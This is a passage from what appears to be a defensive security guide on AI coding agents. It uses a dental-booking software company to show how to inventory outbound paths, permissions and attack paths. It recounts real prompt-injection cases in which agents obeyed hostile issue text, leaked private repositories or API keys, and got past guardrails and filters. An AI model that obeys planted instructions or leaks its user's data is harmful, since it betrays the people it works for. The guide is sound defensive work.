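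This attack only required the model to open a file, and the attacker's script chose what data to send out. Resisting every injection would not have helped, because the model didn't have to follow a hostile instruction. A team that looked for outbound paths only among the agent's tool calls would have missed this one.

Noma reported the flaw on July 4, 2026, and Anthropic rated it 8.7 out of 10. A first fix on July 24 closed the direct route to local files. Noma then bypassed this fix with a web worker, a background script that a page can start. Anthropic released the complete fix on August 17, in Claude Desktop 1.30096.1.

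The pane still opens pages without a request from the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude by default checks its changes after every edit and usually starts the project's development server itself, so it would be wrong to list this path as one that requires a person to click.

Previews could leak files before agents used them. In February 2026, OX Security reported flaws in popular VS Code extensions that show a developer's work in a browser or preview window. Infosecurity Magazine's *Flaws in Popular IDE Extensions Allow Data Exfiltration* describes how a malicious link could let an attacker take files from a developer's machine while one of them, Live Server, was running. Live Server had more than 72 million downloads. OX said at the time that the flaw was still unfixed, although Microsoft had quietly fixed a similar one in its own Live Preview extension. An inventory of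 outbound paths should therefore cover the editor's extensions as well as the agent.

### Browsers built into coding tools

In October 2026, Forever Security published a study of the browsers built into five coding tools. Vendors add these browsers to let the agent read documentation or show a web app it has built. An ordinary browser stops web pages from running commands and local files from reading other local files, and it keeps control of its own address bar. Help Net Security reports that Forever found one of these three protections broken in each product.

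| Product | What the flaw allowed | Forever's report | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A web page could get the agent to run a command after one key press | September 10 | Cursor fixed it on October 1 |
| GitHub Copilot | A page could show a false address | None, since the fix came first | GitHub fixed it on October 13, in version 1.1.29 |
| Codex | A local page could read any file and send it out | July 27 | No fix as of October 29 |
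| VS Code | The same, through a web worker | September 10 | No fix as of October 29 |
| Claude Desktop | The same, through a web worker | July 23 | Anthropic declined the report, but has probably fixed the flaw |

The last three are direct outbound paths. In Forever's scenario, a developer asks the assistant to set up a project that looks like a dull financial report. The assistant offers a link to an HTML file in the project, and the developer clicks it. On a Mac, a script in the HTML file can then find other files by reading the hidden indexes that the system leaves in folders the user has opened. Requiring a click provides little protection because the developer's own assistant supplies the link.

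Copilot's false address created a different outbound path, through the developer. Forever's page displayed GitHub's login address above a fake sign-in form, and the agent's list of tabs repeated the false address. Anyone who typed a password into that form would have sent it to the page's owner.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, found no fix in the release notes for VS Code 1.144.0 or Codex 0.166.0, published on October 28 and 29. OpenAI told The Register that it knew of the problem and was working on a fix. Microsoft had declined Forever's report, citing folder trust. Microsoft has since released newer versions of VS Code, including the one described in *Visual Studio Code 1.146*, so a team should test its installed version instead of relying on the October status. Until that version passes, the team can follow Cornelißen's suggestion not to open local HTML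 files from strangers in the built-in browser, which restricts them much less than an ordinary browser does.

According to Cornelißen, neither Forever nor Anthropic has said whether a fix exists for Claude Desktop. But Noma's timeline, as reported by Cybersecurity360, ends with the August fix for the web-worker technique. Forever's attack also used a web worker, so the August release probably blocked both attacks.

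Forever has a commercial interest in reporting severe findings, but its technical write-up is detailed enough for others to check, and two vendors have fixed the flaws it describes.

### Packages and other files that people read later

Some outbound paths take effect days or weeks after the session, when an ordinary process publishes a file the agent wrote. An attacker who uses such a path may not need the agent to have network access.

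Package registries are a good example, because publishing tools often include everything in a project's folder unless someone excludes it. These tools can therefore publish Claude Code's local settings file, including any passwords saved in it. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 33 of these files, in 30 public packages, contained live credentials, or about one in 13 of the settings files the researchers found in packages. Ordinary scanners often miss these credentials because they are in saved shell commands, not source code.

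These projects exposed the file without being attacked, because the publishing tool shipped it with everything else. Legit Security later checked all 154,420 extensions in the VS Code marketplace and found the same settings file in almost 1 in 100. Most of those files may hold nothing secret, but their publishers probably didn't mean to include them.

Dental practices receive the booking company's public code as a package. The team can build the package without publishing it, list the files inside, and check where each one came from.

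### Outside tools and the model provider

Every call to a third-party MCP server sends it the arguments that the model wrote, and the server's operator can read all of them. The booking company's server looks up documentation, so a normal call contains a library's name and perhaps a version number, but the protocol doesn't limit the call to that. If the tool accepts a free-text question, the agent can include a page of private code in it, perhaps only to get a better answer.

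The model provider receives more than any other outside party, because the harness sends it the whole context on every turn. Tego AI's attack on Claude Code shows how a file can reach the provider without a tool call. A project's CLAUDE.md file imports what looks like another project file but is a symbolic link to a file elsewhere on the laptop. Claude Code checks the link's own name, which is inside the project, and then includes the outside file's contents in its first request to the model. Anthropic had already fixed the same mistake twice in its permission system, but those fixes didn't cover the separate code that loads instruction files at the start of a session.

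By default, the files go to the model provider, with whom the company already has a contract, so Tego AI's headline overstates the attack in claiming that they go to attackers. An attacker would receive them only if something also redirected the traffic, which a settings file in the repository can do. Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files* points out that any contributor with commit access can change such a file.

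Redirection can also be part of a service the company chose, such as a broker that forwards each request to the cheapest available provider. Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* reports that the security researcher HD Moore tested what happens to data on this route by sending about two million unique decoy credentials in normal-looking requests between July and November. Someone tried to misuse them in three cases, although the brokers and providers involved said they stored no customer data.

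Three in two million is a tiny proportion, but the decoys would not have revealed a provider that kept the credentials and never tried them. Moore recommends using a local model or staying with one provider, and removing sensitive data from requests in either case. The inventory's "model provider" entry should list every company that may handle the request.

### The booking company's list

The team's first version has six rows:

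| Path | Destinations | Who can read there | Volume | Must a person act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web fetch | Any website | The site's owner, from its log | About 8,000 characters per request, with no limit on requests | No |
| Shell network access | Any server, including name servers and package registries | Whoever runs the server, or everyone if the agent publishes a package | Whole repositories | Only for commands that the developer hasn't already approved |
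| Email | Any email address | The recipient | Many megabytes per message | No, because the connector can send as well as read |
| Public comments and pull requests | The public repository | Everyone | Long passages in a comment, whole files in a branch | No, because review comes after the push |
| Rendered images and links | Any server, unless the app blocks outside images | The server's owner | Up to a few thousand characters per address | No for images, one click for links |
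| Third-party MCP server | The outside firm's server | The firm, and anyone who breaks into it | Whatever the tool's arguments accept | No, once the developer has connected it |

Data can leave by any of the six paths without a person seeing it first. In the fourth row, the shell runs under the developer's account, so it can use the developer's saved login to post and push. This may surprise the team, since the token they gave the agent can only read.

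The team chat belongs in the fifth row, because only staff read the messages and the risk comes from the links in them. The model provider has no row, because the company has accepted that the provider receives the context. The team records the provider's correct address instead, so it can spot a change. If the developers use Codex or VS Code to open HTML files, the fifth row also needs an entry for previews, with "whole files" under volume.

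Some rows allow much more than the task requires. Fixing a public issue requires reading documentation and, at the end, opening a pull request, but not sending email to arbitrary addresses.

### Comparing the list with real traffic

The table lists the outbound paths the team believes exist. To check it, the team can record the laptop's network traffic during a week of normal work, noting which program contacted which server. The record should include name lookups, which many tools log separately. Every destination should match a row in the table. If the desktop app contacts a server that no row explains, the team has found a path or a program it didn't know about.

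The traffic is usually encrypted, so this record shows destinations and volumes but not contents. It also can't show a path that nothing used that week. For those, the team can place a meaningless marker word in a harmless private file and ask the agent to send the word to a server the company owns, once by each path:

- in the address of a page it fetches
- in a command and in a name lookup
- in an email to a test account
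- in the address of an image in its reply
- in a link posted to the team chat

If the marker arrives, the path is open, even if the settings appear to block it. If it doesn't arrive, the team should find out why, because a refusal by the model is much weaker evidence that the path is closed than a blocked connection. A differently worded request might succeed. To test previews, the team can use a harmless HTML file that tries to read the marker from outside the project folder.

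Public writes need a separate check because traffic to the code-hosting service looks the same whether the agent reads or posts. The team can list every comment, branch, pull request and package created under the developer's account in the past month, and match each one to a task that somebody remembers assigning. It should also search the public repository, including its history and unmerged branches, for the marker and the names of private projects.

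Suppose the booking company does all this and finds that the marker arrives by every path except the image, which the desktop app refuses to load. The month's posts all match real tasks. The mailbox connector has searched for messages dozens of times but never sent one, so the company can turn off its permission to send without anyone noticing.

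## Listing permissions and tracing lateral movement

The booking company's developer connected the support mailbox so that the agent could search it, but the connection also let the agent send email. A permission is anything the agent can read, change or use, whether someone granted it on purpose or the agent inherited it from its user or machine. Permissions limit how much harm a successful injection can do, but one permission often leads to another. An attacker who finds a password in a file gains access to whatever the password opens, which may include more passwords. Security engineers call this lateral movement, which means using access to one system to gain access to another.

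### Granted and inherited permissions

Granted permissions are fairly easy to list because someone had to approve them. The code-hosting service has a page that shows which repositories a token covers and whether it can write to them. The email provider shows what a connector may do, and most harnesses can print their list of tools. The team should copy this information instead of asking developers what they remember choosing.

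Inherited permissions take more work because no single page lists them. An agent with a shell can do most of what its user's account can do, which is how the booking company's agent can push code despite its read-only token. Inherited permissions usually come from five places:

- Files. The account can probably read SSH keys, other projects' settings and anything left in the Downloads folder.
- Logged-in sessions. Command-line tools for cloud services and package registries save a login after first use, and a browser that the agent controls may have the user's logins too.
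- Environment variables. Programs often receive keys this way, and by default a program passes its own variables to any program it starts.
- Cloud roles. A machine in a cloud data centre can often request temporary credentials from the provider without a stored password, so a search of the disk won't find them.
- The internal network. Some servers trust any computer in the office, such as a test database with no password.

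A developer can find most of these by opening a terminal with the agent's account and settings. It's best to print only the names of files and variables. The developer shouldn't ask the agent to search, because any secret it read would go to the model provider and probably into the session transcript.

### Following one credential to the next

For each credential on the list, the team asks what it opens and whether any other credentials are behind it. Those go on the list too, and the team asks the same question about them. If K₀ is the set of credentials that the agent can read or use at the start of a session, each round extends the set:

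Kₙ₊₁ = Kₙ ∪ {credentials that someone with Kₙ could read or use}

The search ends when a round adds nothing new. At the booking company, a search that starts from the repository token might go like this:

| Round | Credential | What it opens | New credential behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repository token, read-only | All 12 repositories | A build-system token that someone left in a private settings file two years ago |
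| 2 | Build-system token | Builds that run any command | The deployment key, which every build receives |
| 3 | Deployment key | The live servers | The password for the booking database |
| 4 | Database password | Patients' names and appointments | None |

The company decided that its agent should never deploy to the live servers, and didn't give it a key for that. But an attacker who controls the agent can deploy to them in three steps, starting from a token that can't change anything. Reviewers who checked only the token's own settings would have recorded it as read-only and missed this path.

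This chain is invented, but private code often contains working credentials. GitGuardian's *Grafana and GitHub Breached* reports that private repositories contain six times more credentials than public ones. It also describes how a group called TeamPCP got into private code at GitHub, Grafana and Mistral AI through a series of compromises that began with leaked credentials. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it has an interest in reporting a high figure, but it makes sense that developers are less careful in repositories that strangers can't open.

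Some chains don't involve a stored password. Many build systems follow the configuration in whatever branch a developer pushes, so permission to push code can amount to permission to run commands on the build machine. Access to a mailbox can also give access to other accounts, since many services let anyone who can read a reset email choose a new password.

### Seeing, using and being authorised

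If a developer says that the agent "has" a credential, they could mean any of three things:

- The agent can see the secret, because the value is in its context or in a file or variable that it can read. An injection can then send the value out, and the attacker can use it from another computer long after the session ends.
- The agent can use a secret that it can't see. For example, the email provider stores the login for the mailbox connector, and the agent only sends requests to the connector. An attacker can't steal the login but can still read the email by steering the agent.
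- The agent is authorised to use the secret for this task, because the user's request calls for it. The repository token opens 12 repositories, but a developer who assigns a public issue has only authorised the agent to work on one.

Hiding secrets from the agent is worthwhile because it limits an attacker to the session and to whatever the tool can do. If the agent has seen a secret during an attack, the company has to replace that secret. But an attacker can still trick the agent into doing harm with a password it can't see. A program tricked into misusing its own authority in this way is called a confused deputy.

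An agent can also see a secret that it can't use, such as a database password that works only from the company's servers. That secret still belongs on the list, because an attacker may later reach one of those servers.

What an agent is authorised to do depends on its task, so the token's settings can't determine it. Some part of the system has to check each call against the task.

### Do agent frameworks check each call?

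*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines whether popular software for building agents makes this check. The paper distinguishes capability gating, which determines the tools an agent has, from per-call authorisation, which determines whether it may make a particular call with particular values. For example, if an agent has a refund tool and the software checks only that the amount is a number and the account is text, the model's output effectively determines who gets the money.

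Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two general frameworks, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three restrict which tools an agent has. By default, none of them checks the inputs the model chooses for a tool against a policy before running it. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer limit the permitted actions and the scope of the key, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount and customer the model chose.

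Developers can add their own checks or require a person's approval, so the finding applies to the defaults. Mellafe Zuvic does not claim to have found a vulnerability in any of the three, and the audit did not cover Stripe's remote servers.

To show the consequences, Mellafe Zuvic built a simulated shop with a tool that changes which bank account receives the merchant's earnings. A fixed output took the place of a hijacked model and proposed the attacker's account. LangChain ran the call. ScopeGate, a control that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, refused the same call. It applies these rules in order:

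1. The tool must be on the operator's list.
2. Restricted values, such as account numbers, must be among those the operator approved.
3. If the call moves money, the amount must be a real number between zero and a ceiling.
4. If repeating the call could do harm, trusted software must have supplied a key that identifies this one transaction.
5. Anything that fails a check or causes an error is refused.

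The list of approved values must never come from a model, even indirectly, because an injection that changed the tool call could otherwise also change the list.

ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it with tricks like misspelled tool names and invisible characters. An earlier version had accepted an amount that was "not a number", because the comparison with the ceiling didn't catch it. Mellafe Zuvic then had a language model attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds and told the model the reason for each refusal. The model made 29 unauthorised attempts, none of which succeeded.

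ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main test. This sample is too small to show that wrong refusals are rare, since the result is statistically compatible with ScopeGate refusing about a quarter of legitimate calls.

The paper also summarises a test of how often 27 models attempt unauthorised calls when an injection presents the harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. The average rate was 60.3% for 12 cheaper models and 18.9% for 15 flagship models, and individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. The test counted attempts in a sandbox, in scenarios that one person wrote. In a separate comparison of injection wording, GLM-4.7 attempted the action in 28.3% of cases after a crude injection and in every case after one that fitted the task.

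ScopeGate's design suits payments because a merchant can list its own accounts in advance. It would be harder to apply to a coding agent, because the booking company could specify which repositories the agent may read and where it may post, but couldn't list every acceptable comment or shell command. Approved values can also be wrong for the task. ScopeGate would allow a refund to an approved customer, below the ceiling, even if a hostile email had prompted it.

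### Two leaks from private repositories

Two demonstrations on GitHub, 14 months apart, show how an agent can use permissions its task doesn't need. Each began with a public issue and ended with the agent posting private material in public.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the first. A user had connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official MCP server and asked the agent to look at the open issues in a public repository. One issue contained a request for information about the author and their other projects. The agent read the user's private repositories and opened a public pull request that included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

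The MCP server could reach the private repositories because it worked through the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. The attack didn't use a bug in the server. Willison points out in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that this one server provided all three elements of the lethal trifecta, whereas he had worried about people combining several servers to get them.

The second, GitLost, targeted GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs an agent inside GitHub's automation service. *GitLost* (Levi, 2026) describes how Noma Security posted an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README files from a public and a private repository and posted both in a public comment.

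GitHub's guardrails refused the request on its own, but adding one linking word made the model treat it as a continuation of the existing task, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026).

| | GitHub MCP case, May 2025 | GitLost, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inbound channel | Issue on a public repository | Issue on a public repository |
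| What started the agent | The user's request to look at open issues | The assignment of the issue |
| Source of the read access | The user's GitHub account | The workflow's configuration |
| Outbound path | Public pull request | Public comment |
| Approval of each step | On by default, but many users turn it off | None, because the workflow ran by itself |

Each attack needed hostile text, access to private repositories and a public place to post, and removing any one of these would have stopped it. But an agent that handles public issues has to read text from strangers, and the GitLost workflow existed to post replies. The decisive permission in both cases was read access across repositories. Without it, the agent could still have done its job, and the same injection could not have leaked a private repository.

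Arora notes in *Exfil through an approved tool* that the user in the 2025 case had approved every tool the agent used, so a list of permitted tool names would not have stopped any of the attack. The important question was which repositories those tools could read.

There are at least two ways to restrict this. In the online discussion *GitHub MCP exploited*, the commenter losvedir points out that GitHub offers tokens limited to a single repository. Invariant Labs proposes a rule in the harness that limits each session to one repository by blocking any call that names a different repository from earlier calls.

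A narrow token is simpler, and GitHub enforces it even if the harness has a bug. Invariant's rule is more convenient for developers who work on many projects, but it only helps if every repository call is checked against it. At the booking company, a shell command that used the developer's saved login could bypass both. Invariant sells a product that applies its rule.

GitHub has said little in public about either case. Arora found no response from GitHub to the 2025 disclosure, and an outside user who later reproduced the attack and reported it received no official reply. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that Noma proposed a warning in GitHub's documentation about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not added the warning when the article appeared, and the company did not respond to questions from The Register.

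Expert Insights argues that GitLost was mostly a misconfiguration. GitHub already recommended giving agents as few permissions as possible and sending privileged writes through separate jobs. Noma ran the test on its own repositories, with a workflow that could read other repositories and post publicly, so the demonstration doesn't show how many organisations have made the same mistake.

This view seems largely right, and it means companies can correct their own configuration without waiting for GitHub. But the guardrail also failed. GitHub had built it to prevent this kind of leak, and one extra word was enough to bypass it. If a company had relied on the guardrail to make up for a broad permission, its data would have leaked.

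### Agents in build pipelines

An agent in a build pipeline can leak secrets without reading any other repository, because the job that runs it often has credentials of its own. In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed an attack he had developed with researchers at Johns Hopkins University against three agents that run in GitHub's automation service. He called it "Comment and Control", after the "command and control" channels that attackers use to direct malware. The attacker doesn't need any outside infrastructure because GitHub itself serves as the channel, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*.

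The three attacks differed mainly in where the hostile text was:

- Claude Code Security Review read an instruction in a pull request's title and posted its own API key as a comment, according to *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*.
- Google's Gemini CLI Action read text in an issue and its comments. In Guan's account, which ThreatCluster reproduces, the agent then posted its API key on the public issue.
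- GitHub's Copilot Agent followed instructions in a hidden HTML comment, after a developer had assigned the issue to it.

An agent can't run without a key to its model provider, but only the harness, not the model, needs access to it. In these pipelines, the agent could read credentials that it only needed to use.

GitHub had given Copilot Agent three extra protections: a filter that removes secrets from the environment, a secret scanner, and a network firewall. Guan reports that he bypassed all three. Such measures have predictable weaknesses. A program can often read the variables of other programs that run under the same account, so removing a secret from one program may not be enough. A scanner that looks for familiar key formats can miss a key in a different encoding. A firewall for an agent on GitHub has to allow traffic to GitHub, and that traffic could carry secrets out.

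The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how the vendors responded. Guan reported the Claude flaw in October 2025. Anthropic found that the attack could also steal GitHub tokens, raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, and paid him $100. It updated its documentation but published no advisory and requested no CVE. GitHub at first dismissed the Copilot report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce.

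By default, a pull request from a fork, an outsider's own copy of the repository, normally starts a GitHub job without access to secrets. This protection depends on which event starts the job. Security Arsenal, a security vendor, recommends looking for jobs that start on issues, comments or the special pull request trigger `pull_request_target`, and that pass the outsider's text to an agent. It then suggests checking whether those jobs have broad permissions, stored secrets or federation with a cloud provider. Federation lets a job exchange its identity for temporary cloud credentials, so a list of stored secrets won't include them.

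In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented related attacks at the Black Hat conference. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged targeted the vendors' own repositories in their default configurations, which makes it much harder to blame the user than in the GitLost case.

In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged says that prompt injection was just the delivery mechanism and that the flaws were in how the harness combined its decisions. For example, the harness approves a command because it looks safe, and later publishes the output by default. Either decision may be reasonable alone, but together they can publish a secret.

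Each product failed in a different way:

- In Claude Code's pipeline, hidden instructions in an issue could run code on the build machine, potentially exposing tokens and letting an attacker change the repository, as SC Media reports. A later attack encoded the data in requests to a repository that the attacker controlled on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.
- Gemini CLI did not enforce a restriction that the operator had configured. Meged had used the settings that Google recommends for untrusted input. Google's advisory gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.
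- Codex could run in several stages that share a folder, and a later stage trusted what an earlier one had written there.

The Codex flaw matters for any permission list that treats each stage separately. If the first stage reads issues filed by strangers and the second has a deployment key, hostile text may reach the second stage through a shared file. The team should assess the stages together unless something checks what passes between them. The Gemini flaw is a reason to test restrictions instead of copying them into the list from a settings page.

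Anthropic fixed Meged's findings one at a time and paid a bounty for each round. He says the fixes were neither inadequate nor lazy, but he learned from each one where to look next. In the final round, he recovered secrets without connecting to an attacker's server, writing anything or leaving a log. He argues that paying for each bypass separately makes the problem look solved while the underlying exposure remains. Novee sells automated security testing, but the bounties and Google's advisory are good evidence that the flaws were real.

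This suggests that a company should try to remove a secret from the agent's job before working on filters to protect it. If the booking company runs its agent in the build system, perhaps to sort issues overnight, that job will need its own permission list.

### Assets and actions at the booking company

On the laptop, the agent can reach three private assets and take four kinds of action that change something:

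| Asset or action | Source of the permission | Does the task need it? | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private source code | Granted, through the repository token | No, the issue concerns the public repository | The old build token, the deployment key and the live servers |
| Support mailbox | Granted, through the connector | Rarely | Password resets for services registered to that address |
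| Credentials in the agent's environment | Inherited from the developer's account | No, although the harness needs the model provider's key | Whatever each credential opens |
| Send email | Granted, through the connector | No | Customers and staff who trust the company's address |
| Push code | Inherited from the developer's saved login | Yes, to a branch of the public repository | Commands on the build machine |
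| Post comments | Inherited from the same login | No, a developer can reply | Automated jobs that start when someone comments |
| Change its own settings | Inherited through the shell | No | More permissions in every later session |

The four actions can do harm even if no data leaves the company. If an injection added a back door to the public code, the back door would eventually reach the dental practices that install that code, without the attack using any of the private assets.

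The team can check the table by trying a harmless version of each action from the agent's shell, such as pushing an empty branch to a private test repository. Many services also record when someone last used a token. If nobody has used one for months, the company can usually revoke it without disrupting anyone's work.

The task regularly needs only one of the seven permissions, the right to push code, and only to one repository. Some of the others are easy to remove. The company can replace the repository token with one that covers only the public repository, and revoke the old build token. Together, these changes would break the chain in the earlier table at two points. The developer's saved login is harder to remove because the developer uses it all day, and the agent will inherit it for as long as they share an account.

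## Joining the lists into attack paths and ranking them

The booking company's lists contain seven inbound channels that outsiders can write to, six outbound paths the agent can use, three private assets it can reach and four actions it can take that change something. Most of these do little harm unless an attacker can combine them.

A disclosure path combines an inbound channel that an outsider can write to, a private asset and an outbound path in one session. At the booking company, a comment on the issue tracker might lead the agent to read a customer's email and add part of it to a web address. An integrity path needs only an inbound channel that an outsider can write to and an action that changes something. The same comment might lead the agent to push a back door to the public repository, and no private data would have to leave the company.

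OpenAI uses "disclosure path" for any pairing of sensitive data with a way to send it out, which also covers leaks that the agent causes by mistake. Adding the inbound channel limits the term to leaks that an outsider can cause, and gives the company a third place to break the path.

### Paths that cross sessions

A path can also run through several sessions if one writes something that another reads. Suppose the booking company splits its agent's work in two. A morning session summarises the support mailbox in a file in a private repository and has no way to send anything out. An afternoon session reads only the company's own files and updates the public help pages. Neither session contains a disclosure path on its own, but a hostile email could plant an instruction in the summary, next to customers' details, and the afternoon session could follow it and copy those details to a public page.

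To find such paths, the team can draw a graph. It has a point for each inbound channel, session, asset, outbound path and action, and for each store that sessions share, such as a memory file, a folder or a repository. An arrow joins two points wherever content or influence can pass directly from one to the other, for example from a channel to a session that reads it, or from a session to a file that it writes. If x ⇝ y means that the arrows lead from x to y, in one step or several, then:

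- channel i, asset a and outbound path o form a disclosure path if there is a session s for which i ⇝ s, a ⇝ s and s ⇝ o
- channel i and action c form an integrity path if i ⇝ c

The attacker's text and the private data both reach session s. In the simplest case, each ⇝ is a single arrow and everything happens in s. In the example, s is the morning session, because the hostile email and the customers' details both reach it and its summary leads to the public help pages.

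Dehghantanha labels each arrow in a similar graph with the attacker's technique and the conditions it depends on, and marks the arrows that a defence could block. The conditions are useful because they show which changes would remove an arrow. The arrow from the summary to the afternoon session exists only because the afternoon session can open that folder. If the team removes that access, the arrow disappears, along with every path that used it.

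Dehghantanha's graph has no loops, but a real deployment can have them. In July 2026, Håkon Måløy described an attack on Microsoft's Copilot for Word, which Willison summarises in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*. When someone uses a document with hidden instructions as source material for a new one, Copilot may follow the instructions and copy them into the new document. The new document can then infect others, even if the original is gone. Microsoft had 144 days to fix this before Måløy published, but no fix covered the whole class of attack.

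The kind of store determines how far hostile text can spread. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, distinguishes four levels of spread. An injection may stay in one session's context, enter an agent's memory, pass directly to another agent, or enter a store that many agents read. At the booking company, the shared stores are the repositories.

### The lethal trifecta

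The best-known description of a disclosure path is the lethal trifecta, which Willison (2025) defines in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could leak the data. He lists attacks of this kind on more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. The vendors fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the outbound path. But vendors can't do this for users who combine tools from several sources, because the three parts may not all be in any one vendor's product.

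Willison advises removing one of the three parts completely. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, he argues that the route out is generally the easiest to remove without making the agent much less useful. His example is ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released in June 2026. It limits outbound network requests but does not stop hostile text from reaching the model. Fixed rules enforce the limits, so an attacker gains nothing by persuading the model to ignore them.

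The trifecta's main limitation is that it covers only data theft. An agent without access to private data could still delete files or publish malicious code.

### Meta's Rule of Two

To address this limitation, Meta borrows from browser security. *The Rule Of 2*, in *Chromium Docs*, tells developers of Google's browser to combine no more than two of the following: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Willison (2025) dates the rule to 2019.

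Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies the same idea to agents. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start again with a fresh context, Meta says the agent should not run autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs some other reliable check.

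This leaves three permitted configurations, and Meta gives a hypothetical agent for each:

| Configuration | Meta's example | How the developer limits the missing property |
|---|---|---|
| [AB] | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's details | The user confirms bookings and payments, and the agent can't visit addresses that it composed itself |
| [AC] | A research assistant that fills in forms and visits arbitrary sites | The browser runs in a sandbox with no saved logins and little private information |
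| [BC] | An internal coding agent that changes production systems | A filter checks who wrote each piece of content, and a person reviews anything that it blocks by mistake |

An agent may also change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts in [AC] and gathers material from the internet. The developer then disables its communication at the same moment it gains access to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because any hostile text from the internet is still in the context. If the agent could communicate again after reading private data, the attacker's instructions could make it send that data out.

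Meta mentions only communication here, but [C] also includes changing state. An agent that can still write to internal systems after the switch could damage them by following instructions in a web page it read earlier. The developer should therefore disable writing too, or restrict it to a place that a person checks before anyone uses the contents.

### Objections to the rule

The most important objection concerns the [AC] configuration. In *New prompt injection papers*, published two days after the rule's release, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because it included changes of state and so covered the attacks that his trifecta had left out. But he objected that Meta's diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe", when untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm together even if the agent has no private data. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil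 the rule's simplicity.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta who co-wrote the post, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, whether or not it contains private data. An agent without [B] can freely write to and communicate with other systems, but only those that don't matter to its user's security, such as a sealed test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

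The reply makes the rule consistent, but its result now depends heavily on which systems a team considers sensitive. The booking company's public repository contains nothing private, so a developer could easily conclude that an agent with access to nothing else lacks [B]. But dental practices install the code in that repository, so on Ayzenberg's reading it is a sensitive system, and the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. Listing integrity paths separately avoids this argument, because a path from a stranger's comment to a push goes on the list whether or not the team considers the repository sensitive.

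Another objection is that the rule applies to one session at a time. A security weblog's commentary, also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), asks whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state. It must include that state if a later session will read it. The booking company's morning session is an [AB] agent and its afternoon session looks like a [BC] agent, so both seem to obey the rule, yet together they leak customers' details. In a Hacker News discussion that the site frontpage reproduces, a commenter proposes taint tracking, which treats anything an agent writes after reading untrusted input as untrusted too. The afternoon session would then count as having all three properties, and the problem would be visible.

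Removing a property completely is also difficult. Meta suggests that an [AB] email agent could send messages only to trusted recipients. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, and the user seems as trustworthy as any recipient. But Willison describes how those emails could include images from outside servers, so opening one could leak data, including links that let anyone download the user's files.

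Meta's travel assistant can't visit addresses it composed itself, and Anthropic had a similar restriction on Claude's tool for fetching web pages. In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had got around this restriction with a site that offered a link for each letter of the alphabet. By following the links in order, Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed this route by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

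For a [BC] agent, it is hard to find content that no outsider has influenced. Another commenter in the Hacker News discussion asked whether a company's customer database counts as trusted. Willison answered that anything an attacker might be able to enter, even through a form, is untrusted. The commenter pointed out that this rules out any customer database that has ever stored an email, although a business may consider that database its most reliable source.

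Supervision, which Meta requires when an agent needs all three properties, may not help much either. One commenter predicted that people would approve everything, which would in effect give the agent the third property anyway. A study that Anthropic published in August 2026 supports this. Partway through a session, the testers replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of 1,053 paid participants refused it. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was promoting an automatic check as an alternative to human approval. Even so, a team should not assume that an approval prompt removes [C].

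Meta acknowledges much of this, saying that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example because a user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule doesn't address the agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or less serious results of an injection, such as false information in a reply. Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege, which means granting only the access a task requires, and admits that some background tasks will be hard to fit within the rule. In the Hacker News discussion, Ayzenberg calls the rule a minimum bar.

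Despite his objection, Willison considered the rule the best practical advice available in November 2025. His main reason was *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks, using attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most of them had found almost no successful attacks. These results are a good argument for restricting what an agent can do, and they support counting paths as much as they support the Rule of Two.

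### Counting the paths

If every channel can combine with every asset and every outbound path, the number of disclosure paths is the product of the three:

disclosure paths ≤ channels × private assets × outbound paths

integrity paths ≤ channels × actions

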